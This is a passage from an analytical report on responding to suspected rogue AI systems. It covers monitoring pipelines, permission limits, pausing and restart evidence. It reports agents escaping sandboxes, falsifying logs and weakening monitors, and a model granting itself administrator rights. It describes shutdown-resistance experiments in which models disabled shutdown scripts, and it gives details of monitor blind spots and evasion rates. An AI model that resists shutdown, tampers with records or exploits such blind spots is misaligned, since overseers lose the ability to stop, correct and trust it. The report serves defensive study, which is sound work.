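If responders compared only expected losses, they could impose a heavy burden on some people for a slightly larger benefit to others. Law and ethics usually limit such trade-offs. When a government restricts people's rights, many courts ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what the measure achieves. Lawyers call the second question the necessity test, or the least restrictive means test. The ethics of self-defence sets similar limits. A person may use force only if a gentler response would not stop the attack, and the force must be proportionate to the threatened harm.

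For AI, necessity rules out locking a model away when revoking one agent's credentials would end the danger. It also helps a responder choose between two measures when the estimates are too rough to separate them. In the example, the expected losses of pausing and escrow differ by no more than 3 units at probabilities between 20% and 30%, a difference too small for anyone to estimate reliably. A responder who accepts the least-restrictive-means test would choose the pause.

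The closest legal model for a graduated response may be the law of countermeasures between states. Under this law, a state injured by another state's wrongful act can take a step that would normally break an obligation, such as suspending a trade agreement, to make the other state stop and repair the damage. The injured state judges its own case and has a strong incentive to overreact. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, sets limits for this situation.

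Article 49 allows countermeasures only to bring the other state back into compliance. They must be temporary and, as far as possible, let the states resume the suspended obligations afterwards. The commission accepts in its commentary that some effects will be permanent, but a state with a choice of lawful and effective measures should pick one that permits resumption. Under Article 50, countermeasures may not affect certain obligations, including the ban on the use of force and the protection of fundamental human rights. The article also protects diplomats and procedures for settling disputes, because states need those channels most when relations are bad.

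Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a collection of commentary and rulings, shows that this judgement is approximate. In one case the United States stopped Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France refused to let American carriers change to a different size of aircraft in London. The American measure caused greater losses than the French one, but the tribunal upheld it because the dispute also involved a matter of principle. In another case Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. A later tribunal rejected a Mexican tax because Mexico could have pursued the same aim by less harmful means.

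These principles apply to AI better than the rules themselves do. Countermeasures require an actual wrong, and a state that misjudges this "acts at its peril" and may owe compensation, but a graduated response has to begin while the facts are still uncertain. Its early steps are more like quarantining a traveller who may be infected, which authorities can justify without proving illness. Article 51 ties proportionality to injury already suffered, but a suspected AI system that has harmed nobody may still call for a severe measure if it could do enough harm.

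The law also assumes an opponent that can understand and comply with a demand. States must make that demand and offer to negotiate before they take countermeasures. But giving notice to an AI system that is hiding could help it prepare. Responders contain the system to stop it from acting, whether or not it changes its behaviour in response. They must balance mainly the interests of the developer, its customers and the people the system might harm, since AI systems have no recognised rights comparable to those of states.

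The duty to compensate may be the most useful part to borrow. A developer or government that had to compensate customers for a mistaken shutdown would have a reason to check the evidence and choose the milder measure. But the same duty could make responders hesitate when a threat is real.

### Severity scales

Responders under pressure will not estimate five quantities from scratch, so several groups have proposed scales they could use instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a warning method that intelligence agencies use. It lists seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. It also sets five warning levels above normal operation, based on how strong and widespread the signs are.

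| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no warning behaviours |
| 1 | Warning behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
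| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That is a sensible dividing line for a graduated response, but the scale was built to track a risk across the whole field and is hard to apply to a single incident. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they did measurable harm to an outside company, which suggests Level 4.

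The loss-of-control "playbook" from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades outcomes instead of warning signs. It measures severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt). A "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 U.S. government risk assessment.

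Persistence is more useful than severity for choosing a response, because a pause may be enough for a severe event that is easy to stop but inadequate for a mild one that keeps spreading. Stix and colleagues had too little data to measure persistence separately, so they used the same economic estimate for both. Their search of 130 works produced only 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion. The playbook therefore has no worked examples in the Deviation category, where incidents such as the one in July would probably belong.

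Gruetzemacher links his classes to measures. For a hostile system, Class 0 includes closer monitoring and isolating particular targets. Class 1 extends to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. In Class 2, governments would shut down power or industrial production and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential disaster. But his framework leaves detection and verification to others, so it offers little help in deciding whether the suspicion is strong enough to justify a measure.

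None of these scales ties a measure to a probability. In their RAND study, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response, and they add that AI companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation. They recommend that developers define their escalation procedures in advance and practise them regularly. One way to manage without an agreed probability is OpenAI's rule that a severe alert triggers a pause if it is not cleared within 30 minutes.

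### When responders do not know whom to suspect

So far P has been the probability that a known system is rogue. Responders may also face an attack without knowing whether an AI system, a government or a criminal group is behind it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency". About 50 people, including current and former U.S. officials, played senior members of the National Security Council for two hours. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that the culprit was unknown. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading around the world.

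Players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. Responding to a rogue AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker could have prevented the right response.

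The players looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Under the loss rule, such measures have an acceptable expected loss for every plausible explanation, even if none is the best response to any particular explanation. Hugging Face did something similar in July when it shut out an intruder it could not identify.

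Players in the exercise also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. This can be reasonable, since the prospect of more attacks raises H. But fear of another attack does not make any particular suspect more likely to be guilty, and people in a real crisis could easily act as if it did. The exercise shows how much depends on attribution, but it was a two-hour role-play in which many of the players were RAND staff or other analysts, so it cannot predict what a government would do.

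### The objection that evidence comes too late

Waiting for evidence before responding gives the most freedom to the systems that hide best. Suppose the earlier detector catches only 5% of carefully hidden rogue instances and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. One alarm raises the probability that an instance is rogue from 0.1% to 0.5%. Two independent alarms raise it to 2.4%, just below the point at which pausing is worthwhile in the invented example. The absence of an alarm provides almost no reassurance, since it lowers the probability only from 0.1% to 0.096%. The danger may also grow during the wait, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

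The usual reply is that steps that do little harm and can be reversed need little evidence. In the example, monitoring an instance is worthwhile even if the probability that it is rogue is only 0.2%. Even pausing every instance that the original detector flagged would be sensible. Compared with monitoring them, pausing would add about 11,000 units of loss across the 999 innocent instances and prevent about 35,000 across the 90 rogue ones.

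This calculation omits the harm done by frequent false alarms. Staff who pause eleven innocent instances for every rogue one may begin to dismiss alarms, and Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor events will make people sceptical of the whole risk. Measures such as pausing do little harm only if responders can clear innocent systems quickly and nobody treats a pause as proof of guilt.

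Responders can also apply some measures without any suspicion. Limits on permissions and random inspections can cover every system capable of serious harm, so a system cannot avoid them by behaving well when monitored. This answers much of the objection, but only for measures that a developer can reasonably impose on innocent systems all the time. Locking away the weights of every capable model would be far too burdensome, so escrow and elimination still require evidence against a particular system, which may never appear if the system hides well enough.

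## Closer monitoring and narrower permissions

A developer that already monitors its AI systems and limits their permissions can tighten both for a system it suspects. The system keeps running, so these measures do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. However, a rogue system can still do more under them than under any harsher measure.

### What monitors record and who reads it

Monitoring relies mainly on three kinds of record. The first covers the agent's actions, meaning the commands it runs, the files it changes and the tools it uses. The second is network traffic, which shows which machines the agent contacts. Equipment outside the agent's control can record this traffic. The third is written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, which is the text a model produces for itself while working on a task. It may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and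 colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents while they work, also records messages between agents and the launch of new ones.

No team of people could read all of this, so AI models do most of the reading. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its system for monitoring the agents its own staff use. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the system worked like this in April:

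1. A Claude model read what the agents wrote, including their reasoning. For most staff, it covered all such output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output that showed signs of tool use.
2. A fuller check also read the instructions and results that the agents had received. It covered everything flagged in step 1 and a 25% sample of the steps in which common agents took actions.
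3. Filters discarded about 95% of the flags from the fuller check, and a summarising tool picked out the most worrying cases.
4. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and reported serious cases to colleagues.
5. Staff decided how much to investigate. They could reverse what the agent had done, look for similar actions, and change the security or the training.

The monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so an alert does not stop anything by itself. Human review is also limited. In February 2026, an earlier version of the monitor Anthropic was using raised about 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts along with machine-written summaries.

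### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the July incident, OpenAI has been extending its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its leading models. The monitors look for behaviour such as deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment immediately, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

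Under the rule, responders who were unsure on June 27 would have needed a reason to let the test continue rather than a reason to stop it. But they already knew that the suspicious scanning came from a hacking test, and someone in a hurry might accept that as proof of a false alarm, even though it doesn't show that the scanning was allowed.

The deadline also depends on people meeting it, and in September they did not. OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

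OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, or by about July 10. A pause then would probably have protected Hugging Face, since the agents had reached the internet but not yet broken into its servers. But OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate with this claim. A monitor sensitive enough to catch this activity might also page staff about many harmless tests, which would make the 30-minute rule hard to keep.

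### How much monitoring catches

Detection rates vary enormously with the test. These are Anthropic's April results for the fuller check in step 2, in the improved version that reasons before it gives a verdict:

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Agents told to pursue a secret side task, with written reasoning | 97% |
| Secret side tasks that Claude Mythos Preview completed on a Linux test | 93% |
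| A set of difficult attacks | 87% |
| The same attacks after a long stretch of harmless activity | 63% |
| The same attacks with long harmless stretches before and after | 32% |
| Medium-effort attack strategies devised by a METR tester | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best strategy | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

Anthropic considers the 32% result less representative because, in practice, the monitor checks a long transcript many times as it develops. The near-zero result is harder to dismiss. The tester spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones, though Anthropic says none was as severe as those it already knew about.

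A flag also has to pass later filters before anyone reads it. When Anthropic mixed five staged attacks into a day's traffic, the filters forwarded four. If that rate held generally, a monitor that detected 97% of attacks would bring about 78% to a person's attention, though five cases are too few to establish a rate. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the filters dropped both, probably because they targeted more serious dangers.

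Anthropic's monitoring did much worse in another test. According to Axios, citing Anthropic, the company ran the monitoring 10 times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It never caught 20 of them and caught 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 in some runs and missed them in others, so its success rate over all 400 runs was between 23% and 47%. Axios also gives a detection rate of 50%, which is probably the share of attacks caught at least once. By contrast, Anthropic reported in February that its monitor had caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and between 98% and 100% of those in three smaller sets.

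The 40-attack test is also relevant to one of Anthropic's main arguments for trusting imperfect monitors. Anthropic reasons that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once. Even if the model had many opportunities and chose its attack rate to maximize the chance of attacking exactly once, it would do so only about 37% of the time. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack, five attacks would all escape detection only 3% of the time. But if a monitor always missed half of all attack types, a model that repeated one of those types would escape detection every time.

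Anthropic's defence therefore relies partly on models not knowing where the blind spots are. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the system's biggest weaknesses, the model did not name the ones Anthropic had in mind. However, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, in a later risk report, the company acknowledged models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe.

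### Activity that nobody was watching

Even a good monitor helps only where it is used. Anthropic's April monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, and its models got into real outside systems four times during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

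Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts in July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

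Complete records let Anthropic find out what had happened but did not limit the harm while it was happening. In a letter to the company, the office of U.S. Representative Casar complained that an April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have detected it.

### Tampering with the evidence

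Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the July transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some of the recorded actions. The investigators saw only small changes. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering, and those that gave a motive in their reasoning wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. By July 13, the agents had not found a way to alter earlier entries.

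OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Its finding and the investigators' may concern different copies of the record. Either way, the investigators' finding is a reason to compare an agent's transcript with records kept elsewhere, such as network logs, before clearing the agent.

In October 2026 OpenAI also reported that agents had weakened its monitoring. This may be more serious than a falsified entry, because it can also prevent the next alert.

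The agents in July seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. That helped investigators, but developers cannot count on it. Anthropic does not consider reading a model's reasoning a generally reliable way to detect harmful intent, because models often leave important things out. It claims only that a model gets little help from its written reasoning on a complex task unless it writes the relevant thoughts down. Even this claim may weaken. On a test of secret side tasks, the share of tasks that models completed undetected while producing long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8% with Mythos Preview. A technical error also exposed the reasoning to the scoring software in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, which could have taught the model to write what scores well.

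### Narrowing what a system may do

Permission limits restrict an agent directly. Responders can:

- remove tools and accounts that the task does not need;
- let the agent read data but not change it;
- cap how often it may use a tool;
- require approval for risky actions;
- set permissions to expire.

The *AGENTSAFE* framework (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) applies these limits to a hospital's diagnostic agent. The agent may read health records but not alter them, and a clinician must approve any change of treatment. If it tries to open the records of patients outside the clinician's care, it can no longer make new queries. It can still summarise the charts it is authorised to see, so the hospital keeps a useful service while staff investigate.

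Limits like these can work even after an intruder gets in. According to OpenAI, one agent inside Hugging Face's systems could read a single server's details, but the system blocked its attempts to see more of the network or read stored secrets. The limits fail when the software enforcing them has a flaw, as OpenAI found when agents got past the tighter limits it had set in early July.

Restrictions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one training task, a model had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do it. The model searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training rewarded it. When responders take a tool away from a suspected agent, they should change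 the task or let the agent report that it can no longer finish. Otherwise it has a reason to look for a way round the limit.

#### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each risky action is less safe than it sounds, because people get used to approving. Anthropic found that its employees' review of agents' commands was weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. This is probably because almost every command they see is harmless. Most users had also turned on automatic approval for routine code changes and simple commands.

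People may pay closer attention to approval requests if the requests are fewer and better chosen. In a mode that OpenAI offers to customers, another model checks any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from July, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Khan and colleagues propose showing reviewers the proposed action, the reasons for it and its likely effects. They would also track how often reviewers overrule the agent, since a reviewer who never does may have stopped reading the requests.

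#### Agents that start other agents

Restricting one agent achieves little if a helper with wider permissions can do the work instead. Wang and colleagues address this by recording which agent started which and what permissions it passed on. When responders restrict a parent agent, they can withdraw the same permissions from everything it has started. If a helper misbehaves, they can also monitor its parent more closely.

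This works for families of agents, but OpenAI had launched most of the agents in the July attack separately. Responders facing such a group need to restrict every agent that uses the same channel, whoever launched it.

### The MI9 and AGENTSAFE ladders

Both frameworks arrange their measures in a ladder, but they start from different worries. Wang and colleagues fear that stopping an agent halfway can itself do damage, for example by leaving a trading agent's investments exposed to losses. Their four levels keep it working for as long as possible:

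1. **Monitoring:** the agent carries on, with more recording and human checks on risky decisions.
2. **Planning limits:** it finishes its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone reviews it.
3. **Tool limits:** it loses some tools or gets read-only versions.
4. **Isolation:** it runs in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results.

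Termination is a last resort, separate from the graduated responses. The level of response depends partly on a score for how autonomous and adaptable the agent is and how much it remembers between sessions. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is calculated from twelve ratings of 0 to 3. An agent with a higher score gets a harsher response to the same violation.

AGENTSAFE stops the agent at an earlier stage. It first slows individual tools, then pauses the agent, isolates it from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, uses a kill switch with no recovery. Khan and colleagues also want a guaranteed stopping time. In their hospital example, the system would halt unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time.

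Neither MI9's nor AGENTSAFE's graduated responses have been tested under realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues tried MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, against 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools, but it blocked only about 58% of attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs trials in real use and against adversaries who attack the framework itself. Khan and colleagues describe a plan to test AGENTSAFE on 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results, so it is not known whether AGENTSAFE can meet its 200-millisecond target.

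MI9's rule checker is also designed never to halt legitimate work by mistake, though it may miss a violation if events arrive too late or out of order. That is a reasonable choice for a bank's everyday operations, but for an agent already under suspicion it would make more sense to accept some mistaken stops.

### Costs and continuing harm

Responders can undo these measures almost completely. But they cannot recover lost time, meet a deadline that passed while the agent waited for approval, or undo a privacy breach after a reviewer has read confidential material. In February, Anthropic let a small minority of employees opt out of monitoring, in some cases because they worked with user data that the system could not yet protect adequately. That protects users but leaves some of the most sensitive work unmonitored.

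The main weakness of this response is that harm can continue while people watch. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that, despite the companies' safeguards, those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust, but it expected that to change within months.

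Anthropic relies on after-the-fact monitoring mainly for actions it can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of catching a misbehaving model. A faulty code change usually qualifies because staff can restore the earlier version. Sending private data to an outside machine does not, so the check has to come before the transfer, even if that delays every legitimate one.

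## Forced pausing and safe restarting

A forced pause stops a system from acting but keeps everything it needs to resume. Unlike monitoring alone, a pause stops any harm the system is causing, but it also stops useful work, sometimes when stopping is itself dangerous.

### One agent, every instance or a training run

The smallest pause halts one agent and its task. OpenAI uses this for a model that works alone for long sessions. A monitor follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This clears false alarms quickly, but it leaves the decision to the user, who most wants the task finished.

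Pausing every instance of a model is far more disruptive, because it also stops the instances serving customers. It makes sense when the evidence suggests the problem lies in the weights rather than in one unusual task, or when agents are cooperating and others could continue a paused agent's work.

In reinforcement learning, a developer has many instances of a model attempt practice tasks, rewards good results and adjusts the weights accordingly. Pausing such a training run means stopping both the instances and the adjustments, since instances can do harm even if nobody is updating the weights. A saved checkpoint lets training continue later from the same place. Customers don't lose service, but expensive chips may sit idle and the next model arrives later. Pausing training does not affect earlier versions of the model that are already in use.

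### The steps of a pause

Suppose an online shop has an agent moving two million customer records from an old database to a new one, in 200 batches of 10,000. The agent has also started a program that copies each new order to both databases, so that staff can return to the old one if the move fails. During the 121st batch, a monitor flags the agent for contacting an unknown outside machine. The responders would then work through roughly these steps:

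1. **Stop new actions.** The software that carries out the agent's commands refuses any more of them. The model may go on producing text, but the text has no effect.
2. **Find and stop what the agent started.** This includes helper agents, scheduled jobs and programs on other machines, which can all outlive the agent.
3. **Revoke its credentials.** Responders cancel the agent's passwords and keys, along with any accounts it created or access it passed to others.
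4. **Save its state and logs.** They copy the text it has processed, its files and the network records before anyone restarts a machine. If the evidence could vanish, this comes straight after step 1.
5. **Move dependent services.** A backup system or an earlier model takes over the work that customers rely on.
6. **Investigate.** Staff find out what the agent did, whether anyone had authorised it, and why it happened.
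7. **Restart under limits or escalate.** The agent resumes with fewer permissions, or responders move to a harsher measure.

Following these steps mechanically would damage the shop. By the time of the alarm, the agent has moved 60% of the customers and part of another batch. If step 2 or 3 stops the copying program, new orders from the customers who have moved will reach only the new database. At 500 orders an hour, about 300 an hour would be missing from the old database, or 1,800 after a six-hour investigation. If staff then went back to the old database, they would lose those orders unless someone reconstructed them. The unfinished batch may also have locked its records, which would prevent those customers from buying anything.

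Planning can prevent most of this damage. Databases can treat a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If each batch is a transaction, the database undoes the unfinished one, so the pause falls between batches. Staff can inspect the copying program and run it under their own credentials before they revoke the agent's. They could also let the agent finish its batch. That would be reasonable after a harmless software fault, but it is a bad idea here because the agent may be sending customer data to the outside machine.

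Safe stopping points also make it easier to justify a pause on weak evidence. In the invented figures used earlier to compare measures, a pause caused a fixed loss of 10 units and became worthwhile once suspicion reached about 3%. If planning cut that loss to 4 units, the threshold would fall to about 1.2%.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

A pause depends on what the Singapore Consensus calls "interruptibility". Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

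It divides the work among several parties. Developers should build the stop into the system around the agent, outside the agent's own reasoning, and offer a range of interventions from slowing the agent down to ending it. Businesses that use the agent decide what should trigger each intervention, in proportion to how serious the anomaly is. Whoever controls the computers the agent runs on must also reverse its effects where necessary. It also suggests an "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions into chunks that operators can reverse together, much like the batches in the migration.

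The Consensus notes that a capable agent may resist shutdown. However, its guidance covers agents that malfunction, are misused or fall under an attacker's control, and excludes those that work exactly as engineered while pursuing misaligned goals. An external stop should still help against such agents, but responders also have to consider whether the agent has prepared for it.

### Why a system might avoid interruption

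A stopped system cannot finish its task, so a system that pursues a goal may have reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody designed it to want to survive. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how a system could learn this tendency.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, people switch the robot off and bring it in. Say that carrying earns 10 points a day, sorting earns 6, and it rains on half the days. If the robot earns nothing on days when people interrupt it, carrying averages only 5 points a day, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, even though people value carrying more.

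Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of the learning rule. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from these quantities:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation, s′. Q-learning uses the best next action for a′, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, which an interruption may have forced. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, but that Sarsa needs a modification.

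The result suggests a precaution for training today's models. If a developer pauses an agent during a practice task and then scores the task as a failure, training penalises the agent for having been paused. Leaving interrupted attempts out of the scoring would avoid this. But the proof concerns agents that learn from repeated interruptions. It doesn't cover a language model that reads about a coming shutdown for the first time and works out that the shutdown will prevent it from finishing its task.

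### The shutdown-resistance experiments

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested that situation in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Each model solved simple maths problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut down the computer. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model disabled the script, for instance by rewriting it.

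In its first tests, Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini disabled the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Without that instruction, the OpenAI models resisted more often, while Claude resisted in 3 runs and Gemini in 9. The full study added newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, and found resistance in up to 97% of runs even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

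Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had been told both to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown that would make this impossible. A model might therefore disable the script because it thought the user cared more about the problems. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that the shutdown took priority, resistance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini fell to zero.

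Schlatter and colleagues replied with more tests. Clearer and more forceful instructions reduced resistance in many cases, but some models continued to resist. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was moved to the system prompt, where developers put the rules that should carry the most authority. We would not expect that result if the models were only confused. Resistance also varied with how strongly the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

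Ambiguous instructions probably explain much of the behaviour in the early tests, but this should reassure responders only a little. An agent that misreads its priorities can still disable a stop, and few real instructions cover conflicts between a task and a shutdown. The models could also edit the script meant to stop them, which the interruptibility requirements rule out. The experiments therefore show why the stop control must be kept where the model cannot edit it, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could defeat a control kept there. The percentages come from 2025 models and varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

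### OpenAI's training pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each research workload before letting it resume. Some workloads needed further changes first.

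OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

The restrictions lasted longer partly because OpenAI determined on August 7 that its upcoming Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its policy requires the strictest safeguards. As of August 18, many Astra workloads were still paused until they could move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run also remained on hold while OpenAI tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment, as saying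 "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

The next pause followed the September escape that staff were slow to stop. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was supposed to stop automatically but kept going after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which left staff unsure whether they should stop it. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

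The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as resuming "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models" in October. The quote does not specify whether this included the large run held back in August, so that run's status remained publicly unclear in early December.

### What evidence should end a pause

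A restart needs evidence about both the fault and the system. OpenAI restarted on July 7 after a shared service was repaired, but nobody had established why the agents attacked it. After the September escape, Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) whether OpenAI would put a plaster on the problem and resume as fast as possible, or find and fix the root cause.

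OpenAI was more cautious with the September model than it had been in early July. Training had already correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model had still done it, so closing the gap in the network would have given OpenAI little evidence about whether the model would look for another one.

One useful test is to put the system back in the situation that caused the trouble. Before redeploying its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had taken misaligned actions, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. A replay is good evidence that a known problem would be caught if it recurred. It is weaker evidence about new problems, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

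Attacking the repaired environment can reveal some of those new problems. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before training resumed. The company concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the attacking agents missed.

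This account also comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents prevent hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

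Groups of agents need testing as groups. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that agents together may cause harm that nobody could predict from the properties of each one. For example, responders who cleared July's agents individually could have missed what the message board let them do together.

Their framework also suggests how to limit a restarted system. It would keep agents in an environment separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted channels, and a person would check their outputs before these had real-world effects. In the migration example, the agent might first read the databases without changing them, then move one batch for staff to check, and regain its former permissions only after several clean batches. If it contacted the outside machine again, or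 investigators could not explain why it had done so before, responders should escalate instead.

OpenAI now wants a written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement-learning run starts or continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* models this on the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that AI developers cannot yet match their rigour. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines call for these checks:

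- A colleague outside the main authorship writes a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it.
- Senior research and safety leaders review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, a prepared plan pauses every related run.

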